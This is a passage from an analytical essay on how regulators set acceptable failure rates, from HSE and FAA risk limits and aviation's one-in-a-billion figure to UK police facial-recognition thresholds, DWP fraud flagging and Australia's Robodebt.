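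Elected politicians were more directly involved in setting the limit for large accidents. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The benchmark was a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. But HSE's policy is not to enforce risk reduction where the concern is purely societal, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards.

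HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues say in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry nevertheless widely uses the 2001 document.

An average can also hide who is most at risk. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from domestic gas was 1 in 1,510,000 across the population of Great Britain, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. Similarly, a face-matching system could have a low false positive rate for a whole crowd but a high one for one group within it.

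A limit on each person's risk does not limit the total harm. If a million people each faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, about 100 would die every year without anyone's risk exceeding the limit. HSE acknowledges that such a total may be unacceptable even when the average risk to each person is low.

### Rocket launches

*Safety criteria*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets the current limits on total and individual risk from commercial rocket launches. A launch may go ahead only if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 1 × 10^-4, and the chance that any one member of the public becomes a casualty is no more than 1 in a million. The public total excludes people in aircraft, who have a separate limit. For staff at neighbouring launch operations, the total may be twice as high and the individual risk ten times as high.

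The IAASS, an international association for space safety, points out that expected casualties are an average, not a probability. If every launch were at the limit, 10,000 launches would kill or seriously injure one member of the public on average. The limit applies to each launch, so expected casualties per year can rise as companies launch more often.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, took its approach from the military. The US Air Force used to allow 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, it changed the limit to 100 per million for all three combined, and NASA adopted a limit of 100 per million the same year. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) applied the limit of 100 per million to commercial launches.

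Six aerospace companies, the consultancy ACTA and two individuals commented on the proposal. Blue Origin asked for a limit ten times as high, arguing that government launch sites had granted waivers up to that level for some non-commercial missions. The FAA refused because there had been too few casualty-free flights above 1 × 10^-4 to justify the higher limit. It added that a standing limit should be stricter than what a regulator may allow in unusual circumstances.

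ACTA objected that the FAA wrote the limit to only one significant figure. A calculated risk of 149 per million therefore rounds down to 1 × 10^-4 and passes, so the real limit is almost 50% higher than the stated one. The FAA replied that nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough for the difference to matter. Its method gives a new rocket with two successful flights a failure probability of 0.28, and there is about a 20% chance that the true figure is at least twice that.

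The FAA also has a duty to promote commercial launches, and the law allows it to regulate them only as far as safety and certain national interests require. It expected the change to save industry and government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million, largely by reducing waivers. People under the flight path bear the risk that comes with these savings, though they may also benefit from satellites.

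The FAA can still relax the limit for a particular company. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024) allowed SpaceX's Starship rocket a collective risk of 2 × 10^-4 on flights that stop just short of orbit, provided that neither launch nor re-entry exceeded 1 × 10^-4. An orbital mission would have had a separate limit for each phase anyway. The FAA also calculated that if Starship failed in orbit and came down at random, the public risk would be 40 to 50 times the ordinary limit, whereas debris from the near-orbital path would almost certainly fall in the Indian Ocean. Because the FAA gave these figures, outsiders who disagree with its reasoning can challenge it on specifics.

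### One failure in a billion flight hours

The best-known number in aviation safety is 10^-9 per flight hour, or one in a billion. It applies to a "catastrophic" failure condition, one that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the former Joint Aviation Authorities in Europe, sets out the derivation:

1. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours.
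2. Failures in the aircraft's own systems accounted for about 10% of that risk, or one accident per 10 million hours. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all such failures together is 10^-7 per hour.
3. Nobody can check that total until they have analysed every system on the aircraft. The JAA therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share: 10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9.

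The calculation thus started from the record of earlier aircraft, and dividing by 100 was a convenience. A design with 300 catastrophic conditions could meet the limit for each one and still reach three times the allowed total.

The figure protects bystanders only indirectly, by making crashes less likely. It is calculated for the aircraft, with no separate allowance for people on the ground. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance, tells manufacturers to consider people other than the occupants where relevant, giving ground crew as the example. The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may show by other means that they meet the underlying regulation.

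The JAA did not apply its method directly to software, because engineers cannot tell how many errors, or what kinds, remain after testing. They control software through standards for writing and checking it. Anyone who applies 10^-9 to an AI system is therefore using a figure that aviation regulators did not expect anyone to measure in software.

### How many trials a low rate requires

Testing alone can rarely prove that a failure is so uncommon. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean record over n trials shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

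n ≈ 3/p

when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that its camera wrongly flags no more than 1 in 10,000 passers-by who are not on the watchlist, a police force needs about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 such people to walk past without a false alert. One false alert raises the requirement to about 47,000 people. If only 5% of the 30,000 belong to a particular ethnic group, the trial includes 1,500 of them, so a clean record shows only that the group's false positive rate is below 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. To show a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 for that group as well, the force would need a crowd of about 600,000.

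Rocket regulators cannot rely on a clean record for the same reason. Even 5,000 launches without a casualty would show only that fewer than about 6 in 10,000 launches hurt someone, which is six times the level the FAA allows. To demonstrate an aviation failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, engineers would need 3 billion flight hours without the failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years to reach that total. Regulators therefore use models of how parts fail, and their risk estimates depend on how accurate those models are.

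The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use and the system stays the same. A camera trial on a bright afternoon is weak evidence of how the system will perform on a wet night. If the supplier updates the software, the force has to argue that its old results still hold or start the trials again.

### AI rules without a figure

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include remote facial recognition and tools that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Article 9 requires a process for managing risk throughout a system's life. It also requires that the risk remaining from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

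The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, so the provider first judges what risk is acceptable. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A high-risk system should therefore have numerical thresholds, but the provider can choose them. If a deployer later changes the alert threshold, the system may make a very different mix of mistakes from the one the provider found in testing.

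The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI inside regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The United States has a voluntary counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NIST says the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, which it defines as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". That definition suits a company risking its own money, but it fits badly when a false match puts a stranger in a police cell, because the organisation decides how much risk to accept while the stranger bears most of the harm.

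Both texts cover a huge range of systems. No single figure could suit both a braking system and a benefits model, which is a reason to set different figures for different uses. HSE and the FAA regulate very different hazards, and each has stated a limit for its own.

### Fixing a rate and then testing for it

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose filling the gap in two stages. In the first, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of conditions, ε, in which the system must meet it. They compare δ to a speed limit, which implies that society tolerates the accidents that still happen below it. They argue that engineering cannot supply δ and that the developer should not choose it. Regulators and developers would work out ε together from the conditions they expect in practice.

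The second stage is a statistical test that treats the system as a black box. For a camera that recognises pedestrians, it works like this:

1. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare.
2. For each copy, the tester records how confident the system is in its strongest wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, the tester uses the curve to calculate how often an alteration would make the system fail.
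4. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ.

The main attraction is that somebody has to write down a failure rate, δ, before the system goes into use. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test without seeing the model's inner workings. Levy and Perl also want the public record to include the reasons for choosing δ, so that the people affected can contest it.

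The method becomes impractical at very low rates. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic braking system and borrow aviation's 10^-9 per hour as δ. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which they acknowledge is very conservative. Even if no alteration caused a failure, certifying a rate δ with 99% confidence would take at least ln(100)/(2δ²) images. For a δ of 1% that is about 23,000, which is practical. For 10^-9 it is about 2.3 × 10^18, and a computer that tested a million images a second would need roughly 73,000 years. The limit is also per hour, while the test measures failures per altered image, so someone would have to decide how many images make up an hour of driving.

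A second weakness, which matters more to pedestrians, is that the test starts from images the system already classifies correctly, so it measures whether a right answer is stable. It does not count people the system fails to recognise in the first place, as Uber's software failed to recognise Elaine Herzberg. A certificate would need a separate limit on such errors.

The scores also do not always follow a normal distribution. They often don't when the tester changes single characters in text for a language model, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The estimates can still be close. In one comparison, the method estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough to check a limit of about 5%, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than 10^-9.

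Levy and Perl acknowledge much of this. They have not certified a deployed system, and they warn that random sampling may miss a rare but catastrophic flaw, that a badly chosen ε would lead to certifying the wrong thing, and that the method does not test fairness or performance in unfamiliar conditions. But their first stage does not depend on their second. An authority could set an acceptable false positive rate for police cameras now and check it with an ordinary field trial, as long as the rate was high enough for a trial of realistic size to measure.

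### Developers that set their own tolerance

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written their own policies on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Almost everyone on Earth is a bystander to such a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

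The companies did especially badly on how they decide what risk to tolerate. Google DeepMind scored 10% for seeking outside guidance or public input, because it mentioned outside research and industry forums, and the rest scored 0%. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be too high. Its definition also leaves out smaller harms to outsiders, such as the damage an AI agent might do to a stranger's website.

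OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to consider competitors' conduct. Under its policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without them, on the grounds that it would then add little to the risk. Limits of this kind can loosen across the whole industry without any change in what the public would accept.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful than its policy suggests. The scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped to write one of the 12 policies. The scores also predate the new version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026. Even so, the absence of public input is among the study's clearest findings, because it is easy to check whether a policy describes a way of asking outsiders.

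### The case against stating a number

Critics of numerical limits can find good evidence in the regimes that use them. The JAA needed a divisor and chose 100 arbitrarily. The FAA concedes that its risk estimates do not support a second significant figure. A precise-looking limit can make an arbitrary choice look like a measurement, and it may draw attention away from harms that are harder to count. HSE says there are no generally agreed weights even for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person. There is certainly no agreed scale for comparing a wrongful arrest with a month without benefits.

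A limit can also act as permission to make errors up to that level. A deployer allowed one wrongful stop per 10,000 passers-by has little reason to aim for one in 20,000, and it can tell the person it stopped that it followed the rules. Whether this happens depends on what the law requires of a deployer that already meets the limit. Under HSE's framework, an organisation that meets the limit must still take every reasonably practicable precaution. Under the launch rules, by contrast, an operator that satisfies the risk criteria has met that part of its obligations. This is therefore a strong objection to setting only a number, but a continuing duty to improve makes it much weaker.

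The uncertainty remains even when nobody publishes a figure, and a camera with a secret threshold still stops innocent people at some rate. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance gives outsiders a fixed reference for noticing when a company weakens its standards. An authority can also limit how often an event happens without putting a price on it. For example, it could cap wrongful stops per 100,000 passers-by, measured separately for each group, and let the courts decide what a wrongly stopped person's lost afternoon is worth.

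Publishing a limit achieves little if the regulator routinely waives it, because the people under a rocket's flight path then don't know the real limit. Blue Origin, acting in its own interest, complained to the FAA that companies would not know it either if the agency's practice differed from its rule.

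## Facial recognition: a threshold chosen by the police

No authority in England and Wales has set a limit on how often police facial recognition may pick out the wrong person. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had a threshold for an acceptable proportion of misidentifications from live cameras. In *Police*, a written answer dated 4 February, the minister Sarah Jones (2026) replied that it did not. She pointed to other safeguards: guidance from the College of Policing, the laws on data protection, equality and human rights, and the officer on the ground, who always decides what to do about an alert.

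The College of Policing's guidance, *Key performance metrics* (2022), comes closest to supplying a number. It advises that false alerts should affect no more than 0.1% of the people who pass a camera, or 1 in 1,000, "in most scenarios". It bases this on "operational experience to date" and offers no argument about how many innocent people the police may reasonably stop. A senior officer in each force then decides how many false alerts are acceptable for the way that force uses its cameras. POST found that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition in March 2026, so up to 13 officers may be making this judgement separately.

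The College also warns forces not to focus too much on catching everyone on the watchlist, because false alerts could become too numerous to manage. This warning is about the burden on the police, which differs from the burden on people stopped in the street. A force could wrongly stop a great many people before its own officers ran short of time.

The College's limit of 0.1% is loose compared with the false alert rate the Metropolitan Police already achieves. At that limit, the force's live system could have produced about 3,000 false alerts in 2024–25 instead of ten. With the same number of true alerts, only about 41% of all its alerts would have been correct.

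A force can also suspend its use of facial recognition. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The force did so shortly before the ICO was due to audit it.

### The Metropolitan Police's settings

The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records the similarity scores at which the London cameras have raised an alert. The force used 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024, then 0.62 for about two weeks in July 2024, and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. Both increases came during a review of its policy on live facial recognition, but the judges' account of the settings gives no reason for either.

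The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, published its test of the system at the 0.6 setting in March 2023. The software wrongly matched about 1 passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and about 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 people on it.

The two results fit a simple model. The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist, so if a single comparison has a small chance f of producing a false match, and the watchlist has N people on it, then

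false positive rate ≈ N × f.

Both of the NPL's results imply that f is about 1 in 60 million. A force therefore influences its false positive rate both by choosing the threshold and by choosing how many people to look for. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists in 2023 and 2024 held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names. At 17,000, the formula gives a rate of roughly 1 in 3,500. In the NPL's tests, a watchlist ten times as long produced ten times the false positive rate, although the College says that watchlist size affects the number of false alerts less than the number of people scanned does.

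The judgment also gives the force's record on the street.

| Period | Setting | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.6, then 0.62, then 0.64 | 1 per 33,435 faces; 2.1% of alerts |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None in 453 alerts |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12 |

The system made far fewer recorded mistakes in the street than laboratory tests would suggest, even though the watchlists were long and the threshold was 0.6 for much of the first period. The judges do not explain the difference. The street figures include a wrong alert only if somebody finds out that it was wrong, which is one reason to treat them with some caution.

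The clean record in late 2024 is encouraging but short. By the rule of three, 453 alerts without a mistake show with 95% confidence only that the false alert rate was below about 1 in 150. The judges don't give the number of faces or alerts for 2025, which would be needed to calculate a rate from the 12 false alerts in that period. Officers did not approach the person in four of those 12 cases, so their review stopped a third of the mistakes, but 12 cases are too few to show how well officers usually do.

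These error rates are low compared with those of many systems in this field, and nearly every alert was correct. A police force with these results has a good answer to anyone who calls the technology unreliable. But the force chose the setting that produced them, and nothing in the College's guidance would prevent a later commissioner from returning to 0.6 or going lower.

### Shaun Thompson's stop

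On 23 February 2024, when the threshold was still 0.6, Shaun Thompson walked past a police camera near London Bridge station. Thompson, a 39-year-old Black Londoner, volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of violence. The software matched him with his brother, and the police stopped him. His brother was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

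The officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking police records on his brother and seeing a photograph of his passport on his phone. Thompson says the stop lasted 30 minutes. The court's account does not give the match score, so it is unclear whether a threshold of 0.64 would have spared him. Brothers can look very alike, so a higher threshold may do little to protect the relatives of wanted people.

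Under the force's current policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention. The policy also creates a "general expectation" that officers will speak to the person after looking at the two images. Most people the software wrongly picks out can therefore expect at least a conversation with the police, unless an officer spots the mistake first.

### Why the court did not rule on the error rate

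Thompson brought the case with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Metropolitan Police settled his claim about the stop, and the case continued as a challenge to the policy the force adopted in September 2024. The judges dismissed the challenge in April 2026.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public authority may interfere with that right only if its power rests on rules clear enough for people to foresee how it will act, and if the interference is proportionate to a legitimate aim. Whether an error rate is acceptable would naturally be a question of proportionality, because the court would have to weigh the harm to innocent people against the benefit of finding wanted people. Thompson and Carlo argued only that the rules were not clear enough, and their barrister told the court that they raised no issue of proportionality.

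The judges therefore asked whether the policy gave individual officers so much discretion that its scope depended on their will rather than the law, and decided that it did not. The policy allows live cameras for three purposes, lists who may go on a watchlist for each, restricts the locations and requires a senior officer's authorisation. One permitted location is a "crime hotspot", an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its growth, is in the top quarter for that part of London. The claimants challenged the rules on where cameras may be used, but did not ask the judges to decide whether 0.64 was the right threshold.

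This made the case different from *Bridges*, in which the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the Welsh force had lacked clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist and where it could use the cameras. *Bridges* required forces to have better rules on both points, but not to justify an error rate.

The evidence in the London case would also have made a ruling on accuracy difficult. Nobody challenged the NPL's methods or its results under test conditions. A senior police official, Lindsey Chiswick, told the court that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, and the claimants offered nothing to contradict her. That finding does not prove equal treatment, because false matches at a threshold of 0.6 are so rare that a test needs very large numbers of people from each group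 to detect a gap. The judges accepted that a discriminatory policy could be unlawful but said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk.

Even if Thompson and Carlo had argued proportionality, *Bridges* would have been an obstacle. In that case, the Court of Appeal found that being scanned without a match had a negligible effect on a passer-by, and that this effect did not carry more weight because many other people had the same experience. It called this a matter of judgement, not multiplication. Contractualists similarly refuse to add up small complaints. But this reasoning covers only people who walked on undisturbed. Someone in Thompson's position has a substantial complaint of his own, and the April ruling does not settle how many such people a force may stop.

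The judges wrote that adding names to a watchlist makes the intrusion on innocent people neither greater nor smaller, which is hard to reconcile with the NPL's figures. The claim holds for scanning, because the camera reads every face in any case, but false matches rose in proportion to the number of names in the laboratory's tests. A force that adds 7,000 names to a list of 10,000 should therefore expect about 70% more false matches.

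### The national database

Investigators use the Police National Database for a different purpose, to identify an unknown suspect after a crime. They upload a picture, perhaps from a security camera, and the software looks for similar faces among more than 19 million custody photographs. With that many photographs, even very selective software finds lookalikes. If each comparison had the same 1 in 60 million chance of error as the London cameras, about 27% of searches for someone who was not in the database would still return at least one wrong person. The database uses other software and often poorer pictures, so this figure is only a rough guide.

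Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* uses internal police documents to reconstruct how the threshold for these searches went up and came down again. The Home Office had commissioned the NPL to test the system, and in September 2024 police chiefs learned from the results that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller.

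The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender, but had also significantly damaged "operational effectiveness".

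The forces had good reason to object to losing matches. A match is only a lead that officers are supposed to check, and a missing lead could leave a violent offender free. But the figures they relied on count searches that returned any potential match, whether or not it was the right person. Out of every 100 searches, 42 that used to produce a match no longer did. If a quarter of those 42 had included the culprit, the reversal recovered about 10 useful leads, along with about 32 searches that pointed only to innocent people. If three-quarters had, it recovered about 32 useful leads and about 10 searches that pointed only to innocent people. Wilding and Boffey report no figure for how many of the lost matches were correct, and without one nobody could tell whether the lower threshold did more good than harm.

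The council's members also had a stake in only one side of that trade-off. Police forces lose out when a search returns no match, while a person the software wrongly suggests may lose an afternoon, or much more, and had no say in the decision. A deployer in this position tends to set its threshold too low, even if everyone involved is acting in good faith.

A later NPL study found that, at certain settings, the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The Home Office described this as a problem in "a limited set of circumstances". It and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use, so outsiders cannot know whether forces search under those circumstances.

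There had been a warning before September 2024. After an update to the search software in 2021, Home Office tests found a sevenfold increase in correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The Home Office publicly admitted the bias only in late 2025, more than a year after police chiefs had received the NPL's findings.

### The officer who checks the match

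The official defence is that people always check the software's results. In a national database search, a trained operator first compares the pictures, and an investigator then reviews any match alongside the other evidence. In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the government reports that the police are confident that training, processes and working practices protect the public from the bias. It nevertheless asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, to look into the matter.

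Human review can reduce the harm, but even good reviewers would not necessarily remove the bias. If officers rejected nine out of ten wrong matches, the people wrongly matched in those cases would never hear about it. If they rejected the same share for every group, and the software had wrongly suggested Black women 100 times as often as white women, the gap after review would still be a factor of 100. To close it, reviewers would have to be much better at catching mistakes about the people the software most often gets wrong.

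The inspectors' findings, reported on 11 November 2026, show that careful review does not always take place. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence (a reason to make further enquiries), not evidence. Some did not make enough enquiries before acting. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the match and took inappropriate action. Other users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes the results less reliable before anyone reviews them.

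The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Their findings on officers' reviews, as reported, use words such as "some" and "a small number", so they show that this safeguard fails but not how often. A force that relies on officers to catch the software's mistakes needs to know what share they catch to work out its overall error rate.

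By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, after more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. That is somewhat reassuring, but the count excludes any wrongful arrest not connected with the software at the time, and nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, responding to the inspectors, said that forces do not log their use of the searches, so a person could become a suspect without learning why.

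Equal accuracy would not guarantee equal treatment either, because police decide whom to scan. South Wales Police officers can photograph someone during an encounter and check the face on the spot. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those they selected in 2025, according to figures that Bot Mutiny also reports, but only about 7% of the local population. Even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, a minority resident would be about four times as likely as a white resident to be wrongly matched in these checks.

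### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Human review does not always catch a false match. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The state police had run a facial recognition search on a poor still from the shop's security camera, and it returned his driving licence photograph as a possible match. Detectives then put his picture in a photo line-up, but the person who picked him out had seen only the security footage, not the theft itself. The police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

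The line-up repeated the software's comparison, although it looked like independent confirmation. The witness judged whether Williams resembled the man in the footage, and the software had already selected him for that resemblance. Evidence of another kind, such as his whereabouts at the time, could have exposed the mistake. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows from one.

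Many facial recognition searches return a ranked list of candidates, with no similarity threshold unless somebody adds one. If a system always returns the ten most similar faces, it will return ten innocent people whenever the culprit is missing from the database. The vendor can still call the software highly accurate, because its tests may measure how often the right person appears on the list when that person is in the database. The acceptable error rate then depends almost entirely on the investigator, who decides when a resemblance is good enough to act on.

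### Limiting use instead of errors

The European Union's AI Act restricts when police may use live facial recognition but sets no limit on its false positive rate. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using the technology in public places except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent a specific and serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A member state must first pass a law allowing such uses, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each one in advance.

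These rules indirectly reduce the number of mistakes. Police looking for one abducted child need only one face on the watchlist, and on the NPL's figures the London software would then wrongly flag only about 1 passer-by in 60 million. The rules also make someone outside the police responsible for deciding whether a particular search is worth the intrusion. But the authority that approves a search does not have to approve the threshold, and the police could still set it badly once the cameras are running.

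Setting an acceptable error rate also requires agreement on how to count errors. Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts from 1,380,882 faces during a five-month live trial, or about 1 in 153,000. That is lower than London's rate in 2024, but Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the Western Australian police calculated theirs. A legal limit on the error rate would have little effect if each police force could choose its own denominator.

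### The framework announced in November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the British government promised new legislation. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police would have to keep their use of facial recognition intelligence-led and proportionate, and deploy it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. A statutory code of practice would set rules for every force, and businesses such as shops would have a separate one.

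The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the plan would go through the Police Reform Bill and that systems would have to be properly evaluated and based on sound science. None of the measures announced so far sets a maximum error rate.

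The requirement to test for bias would not set an acceptable error rate. The test compares error rates between groups, so a system that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 people in every group would pass, although it would stop 33 times as many innocent people as London's did in 2024. The result also depends on the threshold, as it did for the national database. A force could pass at a high threshold and then lower it, unless the law tied approval to the threshold tested.

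The number of mistakes could grow even if no force changed its settings. The government is paying to triple the number of vans with live cameras. If three times as many people pass a camera and the false positive rate stays the same, false alerts will triple too. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* describes the Metropolitan Police's first plan to use live cameras in policing a protest. The government cites a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, where police made 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026 and recorded 10.5% less crime than a year earlier. The arrests are a benefit, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall in crime the cameras caused.

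Forces are still waiting for better software for the national database. In late 2025 the Home Office expected a replacement with no statistically significant bias to start operating in 2026. It now says forces can begin to introduce it in 2027. The police could have reduced the bias during the wait by restoring the higher threshold, but in 2024 they had refused to accept the resulting loss of leads.

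The code of practice is the obvious place for a limit on false alerts. It could also require a force to get outside approval before it lowers a threshold or lengthens a watchlist. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plans, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists who will determine the "acceptability of individual technological applications" among the points on which the plans lack detail. The police will continue to make that decision until Parliament or the new watchdog settles who should.

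## Fraud flagging: a rate chosen by the body that recovers the money

A benefits agency counts the payments it stops or recovers as savings, unlike a police force, which saves no money by stopping the wrong person. The same agency usually decides how readily to flag a claim.

A flag can come from a rule, a data match or a risk score. A rule flags every claim that meets a stated condition, such as savings above a limit. A data match compares two sets of records and flags the claims where they differ. A risk score is an estimate of how likely a claim is to be false, made by a model trained on past cases.

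After a system flags a claim, an official may check the file without the claimant noticing. Or the agency may suspend payments while it asks for evidence, or send a debt notice and leave the claimant to disprove it. A wrong flag can therefore cause a day's delay or the loss of months of income, so an error rate that is acceptable when a flag only prompts a file check may be too high when it automatically creates a debt.

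### Savings targets and caseworkers

An agency can end up with a threshold that nobody chose, set by its staffing budget. Suppose it has a million claims, a risk score for each and enough staff to check 20,000. It will normally check the 20,000 with the highest scores, so the threshold is the lowest score among them. If the agency doubles its staff, it will also check the next 20,000. Those claims have lower scores, so the system's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) will probably fall.

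Savings targets also encourage agencies to flag more claims. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, judges its work on fraud and error mainly by estimated savings, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). In 2024–25 it saved £2.0 billion against a target of £1.7 billion. Its Targeted Case Review programme checks existing claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The programme started in 2022 with seven staff and had thousands by 2024. DWP first expected it to save £2 billion by 2026–27, and now expects £13.6 billion by March 2030.

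In 2024–25 reviewers found that 20% of the claims they checked were incorrect, below both the 24% DWP had expected and the 24% it found in a random sample of claims. DWP says the sample figure is hard to compare with the reviewers' figure, because the sample counted any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger ones. Even so, about four in five of the people reviewed had a correct claim. The savings estimate leaves out the time they spent showing this and the worry it caused them.

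### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt combined a data match with a simple averaging rule and involved no machine learning. Australia's Department of Human Services developed it, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records to find overpayments as far back as 2010–11.

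Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year. The department spread the total evenly across the period, a method called income averaging. A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then have no income and claim benefits for the other six. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so her honest reports of zero income look false. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$450 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

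The figures in that example are invented, but such patterns of work are common. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed people earned steadily all year, which is unlikely for students and others without standard full-time hours. He had warned of the problem in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Ignoring small discrepancies would not have solved the problem, because the more unevenly people worked, the larger their false debts could be.

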